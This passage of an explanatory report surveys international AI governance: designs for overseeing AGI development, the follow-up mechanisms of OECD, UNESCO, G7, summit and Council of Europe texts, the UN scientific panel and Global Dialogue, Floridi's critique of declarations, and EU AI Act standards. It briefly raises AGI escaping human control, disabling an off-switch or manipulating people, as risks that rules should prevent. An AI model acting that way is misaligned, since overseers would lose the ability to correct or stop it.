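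Without the agency, Belfield's scheme would become a set of national regulators, which could agree to accept one another's certificates. A model that passed in Japan could then go on sale in Canada without a second examination. One respondent to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) recommended something similar, modelled on civil aviation, where countries run their own licensing and inspections and a UN body coordinates them. This design needs no new world authority, and national regulators can already enforce their decisions through courts. But a company could seek its certificate in the most lenient country. Bostrom and colleagues warn of such "races to the bottom", in which places with stricter rules lose business to places without them.

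A government could also license several private organisations to regulate AI companies. Each company would choose its regulator, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that did its job badly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a durable global regime may be impossible and recommends that the United States concentrate on governance at home. It argues that private governance is the approach most likely to help countries cooperate in the long run, because private bodies work across borders more easily than governments do. But regulators that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient with them, and the government would need considerable expertise to notice. One of the Millennium Project's respondents asked "who regulates the regulators?" despite preferring private competition to public regulation.

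Finally, many companies, laboratories and volunteers could develop AGI without a licence, and anyone they harmed could sue. Some of the Millennium Project's respondents liked dispersed development because it would happen openly, let countermeasures evolve quickly and keep power from concentrating. Liability law would give developers a financial reason to take care. But another respondent wrote, "No ownership means no accountability", and a court would struggle to assign liability for a system built by thousands of people. A more basic problem, according to Bostrom and colleagues, is that nobody can fully compensate the dead or collect from a culprit who lacks the money. They suggest policymakers consider compensating people in advance for the risk itself.

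The table applies the four requirements to each design and shows who would rule on the vaccine model.

| Design | Who rules on the vaccine model? | Safety | Universal benefit | Speed and decisiveness | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multinational project | Its governing board | Yes, if its lead removes the pressure to rush | Only if non-members get a share | Yes, if a majority can act | Yes for internal rules, slow for the treaty |
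| International agency | A national regulator under the agency's supervision | Yes, if inspectors can find secret training runs | Yes, if members fund the sharing of benefits | Yes, if it can make developers wait | Doubtful if each change needs a new treaty |
| National regulators with shared certificates | The regulator that issues the certificate | Yes, if the most lenient one is strict enough | Needs a separate scheme | Yes, if they agree to act together | Yes, country by country |
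| Competing private regulators | The body the company chose | Yes, if government removes lax ones | Needs a separate scheme | Yes, if governments can halt projects together | Yes |
| Dispersed development with liability | A court, usually after harm | Unlikely if the harm is irreversible | Wide access, but no guaranteed share | No | Slowly, through court cases and new laws |

Most of the entries hold only under certain conditions. A supporter and a critic of private regulation could agree on what safety requires and still disagree about whether a government would withdraw a licence from a regulator that the country's largest technology companies preferred.

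### What the principles rule out

Dispersed development under liability law alone fails the speed requirement because nobody can make a decision that takes effect worldwide or hold developers back while the courts catch up. That might not matter to someone who expects AI disasters to be small and frequent, like car accidents. Bostrom and colleagues say that a strong proposal would "ideally" meet each aim to a high degree, so the list sets no strict threshold, but anyone who accepts it has a clear reason to prefer another design.

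The list also excludes some versions of the other four. A project that kept all the gains for its members would breach universal benefit. Even Forethought's plan has trouble meeting this principle, because the 10% stake would go only to countries in good standing. People whose government refused to cooperate would bear the project's risks and might get nothing.

Another Millennium Project respondent wanted a UN agency that could make declarations but not enforce them. Such an agency could neither act quickly nor slow anyone down, so it would fail both halves of the speed requirement. A treaty would fail the adaptability requirement if every member had to ratify it again before a rule could change.

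The principles require certain powers and guarantees, whichever body provides them. Somebody must be able to stop or delay a dangerous project, every population must get a share of the benefits, and the rules must be fairly easy to revise. A project, an agency, a group of national regulators or a system of private regulators could each be designed to meet these requirements. Private regulators would depend on governments for the power to halt a project, and both private and national regulators would need a separate way to share benefits abroad.

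### What breaks the ties

Which institutions people favor depends largely on their forecasts. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, traces disagreements over approach to differing views of the facts, such as how AI will develop and who will build it. Bostrom (2025) gives an example in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. If AGI is much like earlier technologies, competition between several developers should bring faster progress and better value for customers. If AGI could escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause and add safeguards, which is hard to do with a competitor close behind.

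Two people can share every principle and still favour different institutions because they disagree about one number. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose both want to minimise the chance of catastrophe. They agree that several competing projects would carry a 10% chance of disaster through haste and a 2% chance that somebody seizes power, or 12% in total, and that a single project would reduce the danger from haste to 4%. One of them thinks a single project would carry a 5% chance of a power grab, for a total of 9%, so she favours the single project. The other puts that chance at 10%, for a total of 14%, so he favours competition.

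Nobody has good evidence for how many different institutions would satisfy the same principles. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralising development would be good or bad, and tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. The answer depends on factors such as how much China would speed up in response and how much better a single project could protect its secrets. Forethought's 2026 plan raises the same concerns about racing and concentrated power but leans the other way, tentatively calling an international project the most desirable feasible option.

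People also weigh conflicting aims differently. Belfield ranks three possible builders of AGI (private companies, one national government, and the United States with its allies) on seven properties. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile rivalry and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. A private project ranks first only for feasibility, and a national one only for security.

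Adding up the ranks gives 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others, so the allied project wins if every property counts equally. If feasibility has a weight of w and every other property a weight of 1, the allied project scores 7 + 3w and the private one 15 + w, so the private project wins when w is above 4. By the same method, a national project wins if security counts more than seven times as much as any other property. Adding ranks is crude, because second place can be close to first or far behind it. Still, someone could accept all of Belfield's rankings and reject the conclusion by weighting the properties differently. Belfield acknowledges that the field has "no consensus" on who should build AGI.

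Two principles on Bostrom and colleagues' list can conflict. Conditional stabilization might require one actor to become strong enough to prevent a catastrophe anywhere in the world, while continuity counts against letting power become unnecessarily concentrated. The list does not specify how much concentration a given danger would justify.

Political feasibility can determine the choice of institution before anyone has agreed on forecasts or weights. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would share control of a technology in which American companies lead. Forethought thinks US leaders would give up much more for such a project if they expected AI to trigger an explosion of technological progress, but that they are more likely to hold a more modest view of AI. A treaty that is impossible one year could therefore become possible the next because politicians had changed their minds about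 AI, even if nobody's principles had changed.

### The proposal Bostrom made later

In a 2025 paper, Bostrom tentatively favours a design outside the five. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose special punitive taxes. Bostrom argues that powerful investors in many countries would then want to protect the arrangement, and that rival states would have a little less reason to race if they owned part of the winner.

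He argues largely from feasibility and speed. Companies already develop AI, property law already exists, and a new international organisation might take decades to set up. He expects an international project to struggle with spies if it draws staff from all over the world. He adds that if the United States and China ever became willing to close their own projects in favour of a joint one, they might also be willing to rely on a shared company.

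Bostrom also argues that the design is fairer than it looks. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to almost 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national AGI project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

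That comparison assumes that a national project would give foreigners nothing, though its government could choose to give them something. It also measures overall equality, whereas universal benefit requires that everyone get some of the benefits. Share ownership can be a little more equal overall and still leave billions of people with no shares. Bostrom suggests that taxes, foreign aid, charities and public investment funds could reach them. His model would then meet the requirement, but only with institutions outside the company.

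This is consistent with the 2020 paper, which left the choice of institution open. Bostrom based his case for a company on judgements about timing, security and politics that are not among the twelve aims. He still takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several.

### What the Millennium Project's panel thought

The Millennium Project, a futures research network, studied AGI governance in two phases. In the first, it gathered the views of 55 people from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some gave interviews, some wrote answers, and the researchers took the views of others from existing online statements. Participants could skip any question, so the results are a collection of opinions, not a poll.

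The second phase, a "Real-Time Delphi", ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. In a traditional Delphi study, experts answer several rounds of questions, each based on the results of the last. In this version, they could return at any time to read other people's comments and revise their own answers. The network recruited politicians, lawyers, diplomats, ethicists and futurists as well as AGI specialists. In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. About 39% came from Europe and 3% from Africa, and 76% of those who gave their gender were men.

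The panel members chose to take part, mostly through the organisers' own contacts, so their votes cannot show what AI experts or the public think. Many of the questions also presupposed a UN agency and covered only how it should certify national licences. The panel can still show whether people interested in the subject agree on an institution when given the same list of rules.

They agreed most about how an AGI should behave. The Millennium Project counted how many gave each proposed rule 9 or 10 out of 10:

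- 75% did so for a rule that an AGI must not disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention.
- 74% wanted an AGI to identify itself as AI and never as a person.
- 68% wanted a ban on manipulating people through subliminal or psychological techniques.
- 57% wanted developers to prove safety before a national licence could receive UN certification.
- 50% wanted proof that an AGI followed agreed international principles and values, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD.

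Support was lower for many of the powers to enforce such rules. Unscheduled inspections got 47%, giving a UN agency random access to an AGI's code got 40%, and the power to intercept chips and electricity going to serious repeat offenders got 38%. Some rules also had low support, with only 29% giving top marks to a rule that an AGI should be self-reflective and compassionate. Most respondents agreed that governance should be both global and national, and should involve companies, academics and charities as well as governments.

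The panel then rated how effective five governance models would be. The percentages below come from the published vote counts.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrower AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares tasks with other international bodies | 46% | 29% | 24% | 184 |
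| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful chips in a few computing centres under international supervision | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrower AI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

The most and least popular models were only nine percentage points apart. The UN agency would put an international authority in charge and decentralised AGI would have no owner, yet they got almost the same number of high or very high ratings (85 and 84). The supervised computing centres divided respondents most, with over a third rating them low or very low. Some respondents doubted that any UN agency could enforce its rules, given the UN's record on land mines and nuclear weapons.

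Respondents rated each model separately and did not have to choose between them. Between 179 and 190 people rated each of the five models, and they gave 412 ratings of high or very high in total, a little over two per person. So many respondents must have thought that more than one of these institutions would work.

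## Who acts on the international principles for AI?

Since 2019, governments have attached modest follow-up procedures to particular texts rather than choosing among a world agency, a joint project and the other designs. Some procedures compare governments' policies, some collect reports from companies, and some consist only of another summit. They matter for the vaccine model only if one of them could produce a ruling that the company would have to obey.

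### Reviews, reports and summits

The OECD principles have the best-developed follow-up process. In peer review, the OECD's usual method, officials from other governments examine a country's policies, question its ministries and recommend changes. A government that ignores the recommendations may be somewhat embarrassed but faces no penalty.

Another OECD text, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, comes closer to settling disputes. Each government that adheres to it must set up a National Contact Point, an office that takes complaints about companies and offers mediation. The biologists could complain to one of these offices that the company had not properly assessed the risks of its model. The company could refuse to take part, and the office could publish its conclusions but not stop the release.

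UNESCO relies on its member states to report what they have done about its Recommendations, as its constitution requires. It has also helped dozens of countries assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI, but it does not inspect companies. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, addressed developers directly. Its Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, led to a code of conduct that lists eleven actions, such as testing systems before release and publishing their limitations. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code. Participating companies answer a standard questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round.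 Readers can compare the answers, but no outside auditor checks them, and a company that breaks the code or never reports risks only its reputation.

The AI summits have had even less follow-up. At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 governments signed a declaration on AI safety in November 2023. Ministers issued another in Seoul six months later. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a third, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a fourth. The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, finds that none of the four includes a means of enforcement.

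The summits did have useful by-products. At Bletchley, governments backed a scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UN's scientific panel has since drawn on the report's 2026 edition. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their policies on dangerous capabilities before the Paris summit. The promise specified who had to act and by when, but nobody was responsible for responding if a company published late or not at all.

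### A treaty that lets each country choose

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened a binding treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. A signatory must ratify the treaty before its obligations apply, and the treaty needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

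The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it lets each party choose which institutions oversee compliance. Article 26 requires "one or more effective mechanisms", which must be independent and impartial and have enough power, expertise and money to do the job. A country could create an AI regulator, give the work to its data protection authority or divide it among several existing bodies.

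Parties also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". One country might therefore let a regulator block the vaccine model while another offered only remedies for harm, and both could claim to comply. The convention largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, so the biologists might have no case until the model was close to release.

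Each party to the convention must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention does not create a court, and parties that disagree about what it means should settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

| Text | Who reports? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Governments | Other governments, through peer review | Recommendations and publicity |
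| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states | UNESCO, mainly from the states' own reports | Publicity at most |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Companies that volunteer | No outside auditor | Possible loss of reputation |
| Summit declarations | No one has to | No one | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | The parties | National oversight bodies and the Conference of the Parties | National remedies, or talks between governments |

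### The UN's panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created two more bodies: a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution, which the Assembly passed without a vote, limits both bodies to non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The panel must publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter briefs on particular topics. It cannot inspect a company or demand its documents. Since it may not prescribe policy, it probably could not rule on the release of an AI system either.

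The Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international governance. These understandings will feed into a wider UN review in 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

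The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months' work. It found that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. Policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma" in which they must either act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

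The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and called the evidence that they work "thin". It found that the instruments are fragmented and concentrated at the company level, and that they rarely measure real-world effects.

The panel also listed the misuse of biology by terrorists and other non-state actors among the questions science cannot yet answer with confidence. AI is reducing the expertise an attacker needs, but the size of the danger is still poorly understood. Both sides in the dispute over the vaccine model could quote that finding.

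### What Geneva agreed

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" at the launch of the report (UN, 2026). The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, puts attendance at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts it at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries.

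The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office, they saw four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI could do much for development, if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
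- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The fourth point gives the UN a role in convening governments but no power to decide for them. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

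The agreement on human rights may also be weaker than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements from Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on human rights law. This difference suggests that delegations had different priorities, though leaving human rights out of a short speech does not amount to rejecting them. The legal scholars also found very little in the statements about a forum to keep AI development from endangering peace or security. They thought governments were most likely to make commitments on access to the technology.

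The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the UN's main strength, its inclusion of every country on formally equal terms. This gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond what every country already accepts.

### Is the panel independent?

Because the panel has no powers, its influence depends on whether people trust its findings. The United States objected to the panel before it had produced any findings. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, a US representative criticised the "nontransparent" selection and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer, which reported the remarks, adds that Guterres said the UN had selected the members from more than 2,600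 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Since the panel has no authority over AI, the American objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow the panel.

Governments had already argued about the panel's independence while negotiating the resolution. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Most governments agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

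Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should adopt its procedures. In the equivalent panels on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of all member governments decides the procedures.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has not shown that it is independent of either industry or governments. The panel's report names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or any declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. But they question its reliance on evidence from AI developers, since the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems.

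The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and to keep disclosing them if appointed. But it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it names nobody to decide when a conflict is serious enough to exclude a member. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish declarations and to have a committee with rules on when members must withdraw.

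They also want a firewall between the panel's scientists and its secretariat, which is part of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, an office with its own policy role. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had not wanted that office to run the secretariat.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that it had full discretion over what went into its report, but readers have no published procedure for checking its independence from governments. The critics do not identify any finding that a donor, government or employer changed. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

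### The red lines deadline

More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody may cross in building or using AI. They wanted the limits to have "robust enforcement mechanisms" but did not name an enforcer. The call's supporters included Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who now co-chair the UN's scientific panel.

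By early December 2026 the UN process had not produced such an agreement, and its timetable makes one before the deadline very unlikely. None of the four areas of convergence in Geneva is a prohibition. The consultations on common understandings lead up to the second Dialogue in May 2027 and a review that September. Before Geneva, Ressa had described the UN as the body that could deal with AI, and then asked, "will its Member States move?" (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) carries the interview.)

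### Floridi's case against more declarations

Floridi argues that each new declaration can make matters worse. He describes the international governance of AI as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one issue and have no clear hierarchy. Each institution has a reason to issue declarations to show that it is relevant. Floridi calls the result "normative inflation". When declarations multiply and enforcement does not, each declaration has less effect on what people do, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank creates money faster than the economy grows.

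Floridi objects to only some soft law. Iterative soft law leads in stages to binding rules, as decades of non-binding privacy guidelines led to the EU's data protection law. Substitutive soft law takes the place of enforcement and does not lead to binding rules. It produces what Floridi calls the crying wolf effect. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop believing the boy because he lies about the wolf. With AI, the warnings are true every time, but people have learned that nobody will act on them.

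An institution can therefore keep its legitimacy and lose its "performative credibility", the expectation that it will do what it says. Floridi describes how this happens. People stop paying attention when every summit is called historic. They begin to see governance as a show, and their distrust spreads to other institutions. Companies keep attending because attending is easy and refusing looks bad, but they change very little. Some powerful actors also encourage the confusion on purpose, because it lets them choose whichever forum suits them.

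In his view, the harm is an illusion of governance. The public assumes that somebody is in charge. Campaigners know that nobody is, but they spend their limited time drafting principles, and politicians answer calls for regulation by pointing to work in progress. The people least able to protect themselves are harmed most.

Floridi offers four indicators for telling the two kinds of soft law apart while a text is still in draft:

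- It has an expiry date or a procedure for review.
- It is explicitly a preparation for a binding instrument, with a timeline.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It creates duties to monitor or report, however small.

A text with none of these is "almost certainly substitutive", and even one with all four can fail if politicians lose interest. Floridi judges UNESCO's Recommendation and the New Delhi declaration substitutive on all four indicators, and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts substitutive overall. He considers only the OECD principles "arguably" iterative, because governments use them in peer review and the EU drew on them for its AI Act.

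Floridi's indicators do not fit every one of his verdicts well. He calls the indicators necessary for success, yet the OECD principles set no timeline for a binding instrument. He credits those principles for what governments later did with them, which a reader of the draft could not have known. His claim that UNESCO's Recommendation has no monitoring mechanism also seems too strong, since it has provisions on monitoring and evaluation, even if they let each state choose the form.

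The UN resolution does better on the indicators than any of the summit declarations. It provides for a review, gives named bodies specific tasks and requires an annual report, though it has no path to binding rules.

Floridi then sets three design criteria for institutions. Delegated competence means that a body, or a coordinated group of bodies, has a recognised mandate to set standards that carry consequences. Epistemic integration means combining expertise on safety, rights, economics and security so that no field makes rules on its own. Credible consequences means that people have reason to expect monitoring, reporting and, where necessary, sanctions. No existing arrangement fully meets all three criteria. Floridi thinks the UN panel does fairly well on epistemic integration but fails the other two. The EU AI Act has binding duties, authorities and penalties, but its reach is limited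 and its enforcement record is uncertain.

An institution can have the power to enforce its decisions and still govern badly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading AI company, disable two models worldwide for 18 days. No international body could have done that to the vaccine model. But Tucker and colleagues call the episode a reckless use of executive discretion and say that no statutory process governed the suspension or its reversal.

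Floridi's evidence for the crying wolf effect is mostly indirect. He cites research showing that people respond less to warnings after repeated false alarms, but governments and companies may behave differently from people hearing a tornado siren. He also points to the digital industry's voluntary codes between 2004 and 2019, which in his experience as an adviser had little effect on company leaders.

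Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of his examples of harm, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. But it began years before the government published its AI ethics principles in November 2019, so it provides almost no evidence about whether those principles created a false sense of protection.

### Does leaving the institution open do harm?

Floridi accepts that soft law can prepare the way for binding law, so the dispute is about how often it does so internationally. He says that evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely would refute him. The Council of Europe convention, which he does not grade, may be such evidence. It is an international treaty whose definition of an AI system comes from the OECD. That shows some influence, though the negotiators might have written a treaty without the OECD's help. The convention also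 lets each party choose its oversight body, so it would satisfy Floridi's demand for consequences only in countries that chose a strong one.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a different defence of unfinished agreements. He explains how people who disagree about fundamental theory can still agree on what to do. Two judges might both protect a newspaper, one because she values democracy and the other because he values personal autonomy. They can decide the case without resolving their philosophical disagreement, and neither has to say that the other's deepest beliefs are wrong.

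AI principles mostly have the opposite pattern. The company and the biologists agree on "benefit everyone" but disagree about their particular case. Sunstein recognises this kind of agreement too, and thinks it is common in constitutions, where people can accept freedom of speech without agreeing on what it protects. But a country with a constitution usually has courts to decide disputed cases later. Most international AI principles have nothing comparable, so his defence supports them less than it supports a constitution.

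Governments that disagreed about the UN panel's independence could still create it because they left its procedures vague. If they had insisted on settling the procedures first, there might have been no panel and no report in July 2026. But the argument they had postponed resumed within a week of the report's publication, and by then the panel needed people to trust it.

Whether declarations do the harm Floridi alleges depends on what governments would otherwise have done. A declaration did real damage if it replaced a binding treaty they would have signed, but it probably did little harm, and may have helped, if they would have signed nothing. The American refusal to cede authority suggests that the United States, at least, would not have accepted a stronger UN body in 2026. Nobody has measured how often declarations displace binding rules, and the UN panel's finding that evidence on governance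 instruments is thin applies here too.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom gives a reason to want several bodies even if a single one were possible. She studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, and found that many overlapping decision-making centres, which she called a polycentric system, can work well. Each centre can try its own rules and copy what succeeds elsewhere, and a mistake by one need not ruin the rest. For AI, a country that tested models before release could learn from another that relied on liability, a comparison that would be impossible under a single world agency.

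Floridi replies that polycentric systems succeed under conditions that AI governance does not meet. Participants need compatible goals, shared monitoring and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Farmers on one canal meet constantly and can see who takes too much water, whereas governments and AI companies meet only occasionally, have very unequal power and work under incompatible mandates. The strongest of them can also shape the system, so having many centres gives them more places to escape control.

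His reply is a stronger objection to the present arrangements than to having several bodies. He accepts that national regulators could recognise one another's decisions and coordinate enforcement, and he thinks rival powers could reach narrow agreements on catastrophic risks, where their interests overlap. That would be a polycentric system with the monitoring and sanctions Ostrom thought it needed. The G7 scheme provides some of this monitoring. Companies can read one another's reports and copy a good safety practice, but without an audit they cannot tell whether the company that described the practice has ever followed it.

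## Can standards bodies decide what a principle requires?

The European Union has a procedure for turning a broad requirement about AI into steps that an auditor can check. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The organisations that develop and supply these systems must reduce the risks to an acceptable level and make sure that people can oversee the systems. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies, often private organisations, whose committees write specifications for products and processes. For AI, the main ones are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology.

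### How a private document gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of these bodies writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It gains legal effect in six steps:

1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, pass a law that describes the result they want and leaves the technical solution open. Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.
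2. The Commission asks the standards bodies to write standards for the law. It sent its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and updated it in June 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
3. A committee of experts drafts each standard. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft or vote.
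4. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, invite public comments on the draft and normally vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legislation.
6. Anyone who follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers.

The presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An inspector who doubts a provider that followed the standard has to show that the provider broke the law. A provider can comply in some other way, but then has to show that it complies. Few companies are likely to want that. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations developing AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient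 EU AI Act compliance".

One AI Act standard has completed all six steps. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, on quality management, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Until then, it was a private document that companies could buy but were free to ignore. The Commission's citation works much like Hart's rule of recognition, because officials can use it to identify which of the many private standards count in law.

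If Parliament or a member state objects that a standard falls short of the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. If no adequate standard exists, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do that for AI.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The committee has to work with requirements like Article 9 of the AI Act, under which a provider must eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", which leaves open who judges.

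JTC 21's answer is a draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228. The committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Public comment began in May 2026. The Greek standards body took comments until the end of June, and the German body, DIN, took them from September to 11 November.

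CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. The provider first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It then lists what could go wrong in the system's intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimates each risk. It tests the system, adds controls, and compares each remaining risk, then all of them together, with its criteria. It keeps watching for new risks after the system goes on sale.

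Most of this is familiar from product safety. The difficulty is in the first step, where the draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The legislature left the judgement about acceptable risk to the Commission, which passed it to the committee, which has now proposed leaving it to providers.

The draft leaves each provider to decide how large a difference in error rates is acceptable. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs through a screening program, and 1,000 of them have a disability. The program wrongly rejects 5% of the applicants without a disability (450 people) and 8% of those with one (80 people), so the second error rate is 1.6 times the first. One provider has decided that no group's error rate may be more than 1.25 times another's, so it must improve the program. A second provider accepts anything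 up to twice, so it can sell the same program unchanged. Both could carry out every step in the draft and keep perfect records.

The second provider would still face some limits. The draft requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so an inspector might object if most competitors did much better. EU discrimination law would still apply. But neither sets a number in advance.

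The committee could have chosen a number itself, but it would then have decided how many wrongful rejections disabled applicants must put up with. That is a question about fairness, and experts in software testing have no special ability to answer it. A single number would also suit some products badly, since an error in a job application does different damage from an error in an exam result. These are reasonable grounds for a process standard, which specifies how to reach a decision and leaves the decision to someone else.

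Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised an earlier version of Article 9, which required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". They argued that this was unworkable if read narrowly, because a provider can almost always reduce risk a little further by spending more or by not selling the system at all. They preferred a reasonableness test that weighs costs against benefits, but thought such judgements also needed legitimacy, through detailed guidance from regulators and real input from the people affected.

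The draft goes only part of the way towards that. It has annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence providers can use for their criteria, but they are "informative", which in a standard means they are guidance, not requirements. The October 2025 draft of the quality standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), also put its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an informative annex.

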